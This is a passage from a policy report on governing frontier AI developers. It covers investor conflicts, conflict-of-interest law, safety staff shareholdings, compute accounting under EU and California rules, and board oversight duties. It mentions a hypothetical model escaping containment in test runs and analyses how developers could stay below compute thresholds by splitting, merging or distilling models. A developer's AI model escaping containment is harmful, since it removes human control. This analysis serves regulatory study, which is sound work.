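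Amazon would have conflicting interests if Anthropic considered delaying a model by two months. As a shareholder, it gains or loses about $1.9 billion for every dollar that Anthropic's share price moves. As a distributor, it would miss its fees on the new model's sales. As a competitor, it would have two more months to catch up. As a supplier, it would be barely affected, because Anthropic must make up any shortfall if it spends less than the $110 billion, NDTV Profit reports. Nobody outside Amazon can say which of these interests would matter most.

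Amazon couldn't vote on the delay. Its shares belong to Class N, which Anthropic says is held mainly by "strategic business partners" and carries no votes except where the law requires them. Amazon also has no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer.

By the strict definition, then, Amazon has no conflict of interest over an Anthropic release. It owes Anthropic the computers in the contract, but it doesn't owe anyone a judgement about whether the model is safe. Anthropic's managers do owe that judgement, but they don't profit personally when Amazon does. In the draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic used the term more loosely when it warned that relying on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest" and could affect its access to compute. A supplier that is short of chips and has its own models to train could supply Anthropic last.

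Investors without votes can also apply pressure through their funding terms. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and part of Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity Anthropic brings into use, as Rijo found in the exhibits. If a delayed release made Anthropic miss a revenue target, it could lose the funding as well as the sales. Outsiders can't tell how likely that is, because Anthropic blacked out the targets. SEC rules allow a company to withhold contract terms that it treats as confidential and that aren't material to investors, but those terms may still matter a great deal to someone assessing the pressure on a safety decision. A legislature could require developers to show such terms to a safety regulator in confidence.

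Competition authorities have also examined these ties, but they were concerned with competition in the market and did not establish whether the partnerships affect safety decisions. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed both companies' partnerships with Anthropic and concluded that neither qualified for investigation as a merger. The US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on such partnerships in January 2025. Senator Warren has raised the concern that OpenAI's "circular spending arrangements" with its partners could endanger the wider economy, but this is a separate issue, because circular spending can inflate revenue figures without distorting anyone's judgement about safety.

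### Remedies, from weakest to strongest

Suppose Norwold needs electricity, and its chief executive owns 30% of a power company called Coldwater.

A disclosure rule lets a person negotiate a contract in which they have a stake, as long as they tell others about it. A listed US company must report any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, an executive or an owner of more than 5% has a material interest. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected OpenAI's move towards a listing to bring closer scrutiny of such deals.

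Recusal keeps him out of the negotiation and the vote, but Norwold's negotiators still work for him and know what would please him. The next remedy is approval by disinterested persons, which requires people with no stake in Coldwater to examine the contract and agree to it.

Divestment requires him to sell his Coldwater shares. Giving up only a board seat is a weaker step, because it ends the duty to the second company, but someone who keeps the shares can still gain from a deal. In April 2025 Altman resigned as chairman of Oklo, a nuclear power company that hoped to sell electricity to AI developers.

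Under a prohibition, a person may not hold two conflicting positions, even if they disclose both. The Clayton Act of 1914, for example, forbids anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size.

### Approval under Delaware law and the charity rules

Delaware relies mainly on approval by disinterested persons. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both incorporated there. Section 144 of its corporation law, as the state amended it in March 2025, protects a transaction in which a director or officer has an interest if it meets any one of three conditions:

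- a majority of the disinterested directors on the board or a committee approve it, in good faith and without gross negligence, and everyone on that body knows the material facts;
- disinterested shareholders approve it by a majority of the votes they cast, with full information and without coercion;
- the transaction is fair to the corporation and its shareholders.

A court then can't use the conflict as grounds to undo the transaction or award damages against the director or officer. If most of the board has an interest, the first route requires a committee of at least two disinterested directors. Norwold's contract with Coldwater could therefore be safe from challenge even if another supplier would have charged less.

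Under the 2025 amendments, controlling shareholders also usually need only one of the two approvals, where courts had required both. A shareholder who disputes the independence of a listed company's director must overcome a stronger presumption if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's tests. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* (2026).

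Section 144 does little about safety because it generally doesn't count a benefit shared by all shareholders as an interest. If Norwold releases its model and the share price rises, the chief executive's 2% stake gains value at the same rate as everyone else's shares, so there is no conflict under Delaware law. The state's public benefit corporation statute also provides that owning shares doesn't by itself create a conflict for a director weighing profit against the public purpose. A law meant to protect the hospital's patients would need to define an interest differently.

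Companies can also leave Delaware. Tesla reincorporated in Texas in 2024. Under a Texas law passed the next year, it allows only shareholders with at least 3% of its stock to sue directors on the company's behalf.

Charity law goes further. Section 4941 of the federal tax code bars a private foundation from buying property from its own directors, even at a good price. If a foundation pays $8 million for a director's building worth $10 million, the director still owes a tax of $1 million for each year the deal remains in place, and a far larger one if nobody reverses it. Congress chose an outright ban partly because courts had found it hard to judge whether such deals were fair.

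Public charities, which draw on wider support than private foundations, face the looser rule in section 4958. A public charity may buy a building from its director at a fair price. If the fair price is $10 million and the charity pays $12 million, the director must return the extra $2 million and owes a tax of $500,000. The price is presumed fair if people without a conflict compare prices elsewhere, approve the purchase and record their reasons. OpenAI's nonprofit has historically filed its returns as a public charity.

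### A model for safety testers: researchers in drug trials

US drug law covers people in a position closer to that of Norwold's safety staff. A company that wants to sell a new drug must pay for trials, and the doctors who run them may own its shares. Under 21 CFR Part 54, the company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about these doctors' financial interests or certify that there are none. It must report shareholdings worth more than $50,000 if it is listed, or any shares whose value is hard to determine if it is private. It must also report pay that depends on the trial's result, patents or similar rights in the product, and other payments above $25,000, excluding the costs of the trial.

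The FDA can accept a trial even if a doctor conducting it owns shares in the company sponsoring it. It considers whether the design limits how much one person could bias the results, for example by using several investigators or by hiding which patients got the drug. If it still has doubts, it can audit the data, request more analysis or another study, or refuse to rely on the trial.

Norwold's head of safety would be largely exempt from such a rule. Part 54 requires the company to identify which investigators are its employees but not to report their holdings, presumably because the FDA can assume that employees have a financial interest in the company. A university researcher who tests Norwold's model and owns $60,000 of its shares would have to report them once the company was listed.

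The larger difference is who receives the disclosure. The FDA employs reviewers who can reanalyse the trial data, and it decides whether the drug goes on sale. It bars those reviewers from owning shares in the companies it chiefly regulates. US law gives no agency the same general power over AI models, so the people reading a notice of the safety team's shareholdings could not rerun the tests or stop the release.

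### What disclosure does to advice

Experiments suggest that telling people about an adviser's conflict of interest can make the advice they receive worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from another student who had seen it close up. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was too high suggested about $20 on average if the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did.

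The estimators discounted the advice once they knew about the conflict, but too little to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their average estimate rose from just under $17 to just over $18, so they did worse and the advisers earned more. The advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, or because they felt free to mislead people who had been warned.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure the person receiving advice to follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that after learning of an adviser's conflict, people trusted the adviser less but followed the advice more often, apparently because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or change their minds later.

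*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and in the stated source of funding. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the summary named a company as the funder as when it named the US National Institutes of Health. The doctors marked down rigorous company trials as much as weak ones. Readers of an AI safety report might likewise discount the work of a careful tester who owns shares in the developer as much as that of a careless one.

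The results are more encouraging when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers turn down the payment that created the conflict, and advisers were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. A disclosure rule might therefore work well for Norwold's outside testers, who could sell their shares before they start. Norwold's employees are less able to avoid the conflict because they receive shares as part of their pay. Students guessing at coins also differ greatly from engineers testing a model, so the experiments are better at showing how disclosure can backfire than at predicting how often it would.

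### The hard case: safety staff who own shares

AI developers pay much of their staff's wages in shares, including the wages of people who test models for danger. A stock-market listing makes the shares easier to sell, as *Anthropic files for IPO* (Tom's Hardware) pointed out.

Suppose a Norwold safety researcher owns $4 million of its shares, and delaying a model's release by eight weeks would lower the share price by 5%. The delay would cost her $200,000. If releasing the model now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless, her expected loss from the release is $40,000. She therefore has a financial incentive to favour the release unless the chance of disaster exceeds 5%. Her shares do give her some reason to prevent a disaster, but the public has a much stronger one, because it also bears harm that isn't reflected in Norwold's share price. The public might therefore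 want the delay even if the chance of disaster were far below 5%.

None of this shows that she would give in. OpenAI's crisis of 2023 shows how hard it is to infer motives from shareholdings. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that after the board dismissed Altman, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares that his dismissal had put in doubt. The employees also rejected claims that OpenAI was moving too fast for safety. They may have acted from self-interest, from loyalty, or because they thought the board had blundered.

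A ban on shareholding would remove the researcher's financial interest in Norwold's share price, though she would still depend on the company for her salary and promotion. The ban could also change who does the job. Norwold could raise salaries to make up for the lost shares, but a young company may not have the cash. If total pay fell, the best testers might move to product teams, where they could still own shares. The safety team would then be more independent but less able to find problems. Some people would take the job for its own sake, but how many is unknown, so the ban could improve safety or harm it.

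Banking law has a milder rule. The EU requires banks to pay their risk and compliance staff for doing that work well, whatever the results of the business units they oversee. For Norwold, a similar rule would forbid a bonus that depends on releasing a model by a certain date but would let the researcher keep her shares. Norwold could also have her sell the shares on a schedule fixed long in advance, so that she could not time her sales around a release. She would still care about the share price, but less about its changes in any one week. For the releases that matter most, the law could also require an outside tester who owns no shares and whose pay doesn't depend on the result.

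## Compute accounting: counting what a model used and what it was used for

Compute is the computation that goes into training or running AI models. Compute accounting means measuring and recording how much of it a developer uses, for which model and for what purpose. Lawmakers have used compute to decide which models and companies to regulate, partly because it is easier to observe than a safety researcher's motives. Training a model leaves physical traces in chips, electricity bills and usage logs.

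People use the word "compute" for three quantities. Operations are the calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, that go into one model. Capacity is the hardware that a developer owns or rents, measured in chips or gigawatts of power. Allocation is how the developer divides its capacity among training, experiments, serving customers and safety work.

Suppose Norwold rents 100,000 chips and trains its new model on half of them for 60 days. The training takes 3 million of the 36.5 million chip-days Norwold has in a year, or about 8%. A law that counts the operations used to train that model covers this 8% and leaves out whatever Norwold did with the rest.

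Capacity also needs a careful definition, because the company that owns the chips may not be the one using them. A reporting rule has to specify whether it applies to the owner, the tenant or both. Otherwise, the same chips may be counted twice or not at all. OpenAI gave its capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 0.6 in 2024, with 1.9 projected for 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. It owned few chips in 2024 and relied on cloud companies. Google and Meta own their hardware, but their AI laboratories share it with cloud customers and services such as recommender systems. Epoch AI, which tracks the industry's computing, guesses that each laboratory gets roughly half of its company's capacity. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

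### Two ways to count operations

A developer that knows the size of its model and the amount of training data can use this approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

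Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's threshold of 10^26.

Suppose the developer then adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If this stage takes 7 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, just above California's threshold. This hypothetical stage is large. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model, but developers have since relied on it more.

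Many recent models are sparse, meaning each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, the formula should count only the parameters each token uses, called active parameters. A sparse model might have 10^12 parameters in total but use only 5 × 10^10 for any one token. Training it on 3 × 10^13 tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. An outsider who knew only the total number of parameters would calculate 1.8 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above both.

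The other method starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. In Norwold's case, 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, run at 40% utilisation for 60 days (5.184 million seconds), performing about 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

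This figure depends heavily on the utilisation rate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed rates of 15% to 35% for the main training runs of two Chinese developers. At those rates, Norwold's run would come to between 3.9 × 10^25 and 9.1 × 10^25, below California's threshold. Norwold can look up its utilisation in its own logs, but an outsider usually has to assume a figure.

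Outsiders can sometimes estimate the other inputs. Epoch AI used satellite images of an Arizona data centre and other evidence to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the equivalent of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the high ends about 5.6 × 10^26. For OpenAI's video model Sora Turbo, Epoch's estimate ranged from 10^24 to 10^26 operations, or from a tenth of the EU's threshold to California's threshold. Estimates like these can identify a model far above a threshold, but they can't establish whether a model near the threshold has crossed it.

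### What the EU counts

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities that bring systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count operations and accept either of the two methods. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

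The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, and any training the provider does after release. If Norwold uses one model to write 100 practice problems and keeps the best ten as private training data for another, it must count the operations used to write all 100. If it builds a model by merging the parameters of two earlier ones, it must count the compute used to train both.

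Several other uses of compute stay out of the total:

- testing a model for dangers, because this doesn't make it more capable;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that contribute only through what people learnt from them;
- generating artificial data that anyone can obtain;
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from;
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

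A discarded training run is a harder case. Suppose Norwold uses 2 × 10^25 operations on a run, finds a fault in the data, deletes the result and starts again. By the guidelines' reasoning, the first attempt doesn't count, because Norwold kept only what it learned from it. If Norwold kept the parameters from the first half of the run and continued training from them, the operations in that half would count.

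A provider must estimate its training compute before the main training run begins. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant digits and explaining its method. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use.

The guidelines require an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate to within 30%. If Norwold estimates 9.0 × 10^24, the true figure could be from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Norwold could therefore make an honest and permissible estimate that falls below the threshold when the true figure is above it.

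A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but the European Commission doesn't accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 1.2 × 10^25. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure may use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. When the Commission wrote the rule, it expected few modifications to reach this level.

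### What California counts

California's SB 53 gives much less detail. In AGORA's copy of the law, the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law doesn't mention compute used for synthetic training data, merged models or discarded runs.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
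| Original training run | counts | counts |
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | counts | counts |
| Generating private training data | counts | not mentioned |
| Earlier models merged into the new one | counts | not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | doesn't count | not mentioned |
| Tests for danger | doesn't count | not mentioned |

These gaps could decide whether a model is covered. Suppose that, of the 7 × 10^25 operations in the reinforcement learning stage, 5 × 10^25 were used to generate the model's attempts and 2 × 10^25 to adjust its parameters. A developer that left out the attempts would report a total of 5.6 × 10^25 and treat the model as exempt. The natural reading of "computing for" reinforcement learning includes the attempts, but a court might have to decide.

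The law is also unclear about models that others modify. If a small company fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model, the combined training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the small company isn't one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that bill had a separate test for fine-tuned models and covered other models only if their training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations.

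SB 53 does not require a developer to report its compute count to anyone. The developer works out for itself whether the law applies, and it doesn't have to publish the count when it releases a model. A company that calculated 9.5 × 10^25 could keep the figure to itself, and the state would have no filing to check.

### Federal reporting from 2023 to 2025

The US government briefly had the beginnings of a reporting system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies that were training or planning to train very capable models to report to the Commerce Department. The reports had to cover the training, how the companies protected the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations,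 or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

The order also required anyone who acquired or held a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, were linked by fast connections, and had a combined theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, which is equivalent to 100,000 chips like Norwold's. Neither of Norwold's data centres would have reached that threshold, because each has 50,000 chips, yet one of them trained a model with more than 10^26 operations in two months. Using both tests, one for training compute and one for cluster capacity, works better than using either alone.

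In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, planned to start training one within six months, or had a cluster above the capacity threshold. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies at first.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalised the rule. Congress has not passed a replacement. In late 2026, developers training models of any size in the United States still have no general federal duty to report how much compute they used, and the White House Accord, which is voluntary, does not create one.

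### How developers divide their compute

The figures on allocation come mostly from documents meant for investors. Epoch AI used press reports of such documents to estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. The first figure combines $3 billion for training with $2 billion for research. Epoch doubled the $1 billion that the documents gave for research, because they said the cost was spread over "multiple years" and Epoch assumed two. If the period was three years, research would have cost $3 billion and the total would have been $6 billion. The documents also dated from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection.

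Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of OpenAI's released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Denain and Wu put the share spent on final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI and, using listing documents, at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The shares of computing operations may be higher than these shares of spending, because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run. Even so, most research spending probably goes to work that doesn't count toward a threshold for a single model.

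Anthropic's prospectus is more reliable than a leak but not much more detailed. The company's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion for serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimated that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.93 billion. Anthropic described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and didn't disclose how it decides the split. Neither breakdown lists safety separately.

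### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that six people familiar with the team said it never received close to that. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month and didn't respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share was around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

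The sources were anonymous, but they agreed with each other and with Leike. It is harder to establish what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year.

The promise also referred to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and its capacity then grew quickly. If "secured" meant the 0.2 gigawatts it had that year, a fifth would have been 0.04 gigawatts, or 6.7% of OpenAI's capacity in 2024 and about 2% of the capacity it projected for 2025. If the promise also meant 5% a year, the team was due only 0.01 gigawatts, or 1.7% of the 2024 capacity, which is within the range the New Yorker reported. OpenAI may have secured much more than it was already using, in which case the team was due more. But the wording was so loose that OpenAI could have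 argued it was on schedule while giving the team 2% of its compute.

The age of the hardware also matters. The European Commission's worked examples use a peak speed of about 300 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's A100 chip and 989 trillion for the newer H100. If a company has 20 A100s and 80 H100s and gives the A100s to its safety team, the team has 20% of the chips but only 7% of the computing power.

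### Whether an outsider could check a figure for safety compute

The EU has a rule on resources for safety, but it sets no percentage. The Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give the people responsible for managing systemic risk appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and compute. An outsider could establish that a risk team had no compute, but would struggle to prove that a small amount was inappropriate.

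The percentage of compute used for safety would be as hard to define as safety spending. Suppose Norwold's 100,000 chips ran for 876 million chip-hours in a year, and it reports that 40 million of these, or 4.6%, went to safety. Training the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests took 25 million, tests for dangerous capabilities took 10 million, and research into whether models hide their aims took 5 million. Without the training, which customers want anyway, the share falls to 1.7%, and the research alone is about 0.6%. Even a test of whether a model can break into computers also shows the product team how well it writes code.

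An auditor could check part of this. The software that assigns chips to jobs normally records who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. The auditor could compare the total with the cloud provider's bill, which would make it hard for Norwold to invent chip-hours. The label on each job would be harder to check. The auditor could read the code for a sample of jobs and catch a product experiment filed under safety, but competent people would disagree about the right label for much of the work.

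The easiest definition to check would cover a short list of activities, such as running named tests on a named model before release. The EU guidelines already come close to such a definition, because they exclude "purely diagnostic" work from the training count. The exclusion is sensible because extra testing could otherwise push a model over the threshold. But it gives a developer near the threshold a reason to label doubtful work as diagnostic, and a quota for safety compute would add another reason. Norwold could also meet a quota by running the same easy test repeatedly.

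A record of requests would be more useful than a percentage. The law could require Norwold to log each time its safety staff asked for compute, how much they asked for, how much they received and who refused the rest. Nobody would have to define safety compute, because the log would cover whatever the named staff requested. At OpenAI, such a log would have shown whether managers had refused the team's requests. Managers could still discourage people from asking. A refusal might also be justified, since product teams are short of chips too. Like SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, this requirement would be procedural, and the company would still decide how to divide its compute.

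Some of this information should stay confidential. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that details of a developer's compute allocation could reveal a new training run to competitors long before release. News that one company had moved a lot of compute to automated research might also make others rush to do the same. They suggest publishing summaries and giving regulators the details in private. California already has a suitable channel, because SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

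### How developers could stay below a threshold

A developer could try to split the training between models. If Norwold trained two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and merged them, the total under the EU guidelines would be 1.2 × 10^26. California might reach the same total by treating the merger as a material modification, but SB 53 doesn't specify that it is one.

Splitting the work between independent companies is harder for the EU to catch. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and sells it to another, which adds 2.9 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.19 × 10^25. The first company stayed below the 10^25 threshold and the second added less than a third of the original compute, so neither seems to have a duty to notify. The guidelines do attribute the work to the first company if the second is acting on its behalf, and the Commission could designate the model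 if it learnt of it.

Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, giving it some of the larger model's abilities with relatively little compute. Suppose a parent model with 2 × 10^11 parameters generates 10^13 tokens of private training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the model's parameters aren't being adjusted, so producing the data takes 4 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 2 × 10^10 parameters on the data takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The EU guidelines don't count the parent's own training, so the total is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the threshold.

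When one company owns both models, the parent model will often be above the threshold already, so the company is at least under supervision. The risk is greater when the company that distils a model is unrelated to the parent model's developer. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. Legislators could write a separate test for distilled models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. Duties placed on large developers as companies would also cover the small models those developers make, but not models from a small company.

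Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses to answer questions, unless the developer trains a model on the answers. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often do better when allowed to write more. A model with 2 × 10^11 parameters that writes 100,000 tokens per answer uses about 4 × 10^16 operations each time. A billion such answers take 4 × 10^25 operations, more than the 3.6 × 10^25 used in the main training run in the earlier example. Charnock and colleagues note that compute used this way can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute suggests. They propose that developers disclose what share of their internal use goes to the models they deploy for sensitive work such as AI research. A simpler remedy is to require tests that give the model as much computing time as a well-funded user could afford.

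### Compute as a measure of danger

Even an accurate count of compute is only loosely related to danger. The final training run of OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than that of the earlier GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more in total once experiments are included. Training methods also improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability. A chess program trained with 10^24 operations is harmless, but a much smaller model trained on the genomes of viruses might help someone make a weapon, which is why Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models.

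The European Commission concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability. It still prefers compute because a single number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. They can make that estimate before training starts, when there is no model to test. A threshold based on measured dangers would fit the law's purpose more closely, but the developer would have to investigate those dangers before anyone knew whether the law applied.

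Thresholds also go out of date. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 figure or add other indicators without a new act of the legislature. California's legislature considered letting the Attorney General adjust SB 53's definitions by regulation but removed that power, according to the California State Assembly. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so a new figure requires a new law.

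How much these errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. If crossing 10^26 operations requires Norwold to test its model and publish the results, the company spends some staff time testing a model that turns out to be harmless. If crossing it made the release illegal, Norwold would lose that harmless product, while a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could still go on sale. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must test for dangers, but a poor way to decide which models to ban.

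## Board structure: who can overrule the chief executive

A compute threshold can require Norwold to test its model, but someone still has to decide what to do about the three escapes in a hundred runs. The head of safety works for the chief executive and can't overrule him, but the board of directors can. Under Delaware law, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. In a large company, the directors leave the daily work to executives and approve only the biggest decisions. Most directors have other jobs, so they depend on the executives for nearly everything they know about the company.

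### What courts check

Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. When shareholders sue over a decision, the court applies the business judgment rule and presumes that the directors acted honestly, on adequate information, and in what they believed to be the company's interest. Unless the shareholders rebut that presumption, the court doesn't consider whether the decision was wise.

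Suppose Norwold's directors read memos from the heads of safety and product, question both for an afternoon, and vote to release the model. The model then escapes from a customer's network and the share price halves. If shareholders sued, the directors would almost certainly win. They would also win if they had voted for the eight-week delay and a rival had taken Norwold's customers. Judges defend the rule by saying that they know less about business than directors do and that almost any risk looks foolish after a disaster. They add that shareholders can spread their money over many companies and want directors to take risks. That last reason is weaker when hospital patients bear part of the risk.

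The rule doesn't protect directors who fail to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, agreed to sell it after a two-hour meeting, without getting a valuation or reading the contract. Although the price was well above the market price, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent in reaching the decision. Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. Shareholders seeking damages from directors now usually have to show disloyalty or bad faith.

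### The duty to watch

Directors often do harm by deciding nothing, because they never hear of the problem. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting breaches of the law to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court made this part of the duty of loyalty, but held that directors are liable only if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it.

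For two decades, shareholders who sued directors for failing to oversee a company nearly always lost. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed how they could win. Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had seen positive tests for years. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule that managers report it. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals and government inspectors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, reasoning that these were the managers' arrangements and that the board needed its own way of learning about a "mission critical" risk. In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing's board after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people, and the directors settled for $237.5 million,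 which their insurers paid.

Catastrophic risk is probably as central to a company that sells only AI models as food safety is to one that sells only ice cream. If so, a developer's board needs a regular way to hear about bad test results. Norwold's directors would be exposed to liability if nobody had told them about the containment test and they had never arranged to hear about such results, but they would be fairly safe if they had heard about it, discussed it, and released the model anyway.

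*Caremark* also doesn't make directors liable for misjudging business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages for that reason. The successful cases mostly involve breaches of law or safety regulation, so a safety statute changes what directors owe under company law. Once California's SB 53 obliges Norwold to follow its own safety framework, directors who knowingly let managers ignore the framework are letting the company break the law, and the business judgment rule doesn't protect them.

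Delaware's judges examine directors' loyalty and process but seldom the decision itself, which is close to the division this report considers between what law can regulate and what it should leave to AI developers. But the judges developed this approach to protect shareholders, and ordinarily only shareholders can bring these suits. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), an investor argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage Meta might do to other companies its shareholders own. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, holding that directors of an ordinary corporation serve its shareholders as owners of that one company.

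### What a public benefit corporation adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a public purpose. This duty lets directors be cautious if they want to, because a shareholder can't win a lawsuit simply by showing that the directors gave up profit for safety.

The Delaware statute puts less pressure on directors who don't want to be cautious. Under the statute, a director satisfies the balancing duty by making a decision that is informed, disinterested, and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Norwold's directors could meet that test with either answer. The statute also gives the people affected no rights of their own. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.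 At a market value of $2 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would be worth $40 billion, so the listing made such a suit much easier to bring but did little to improve its chances of success.

Anthropic and OpenAI both added a body above the board to choose directors with the mission in mind.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

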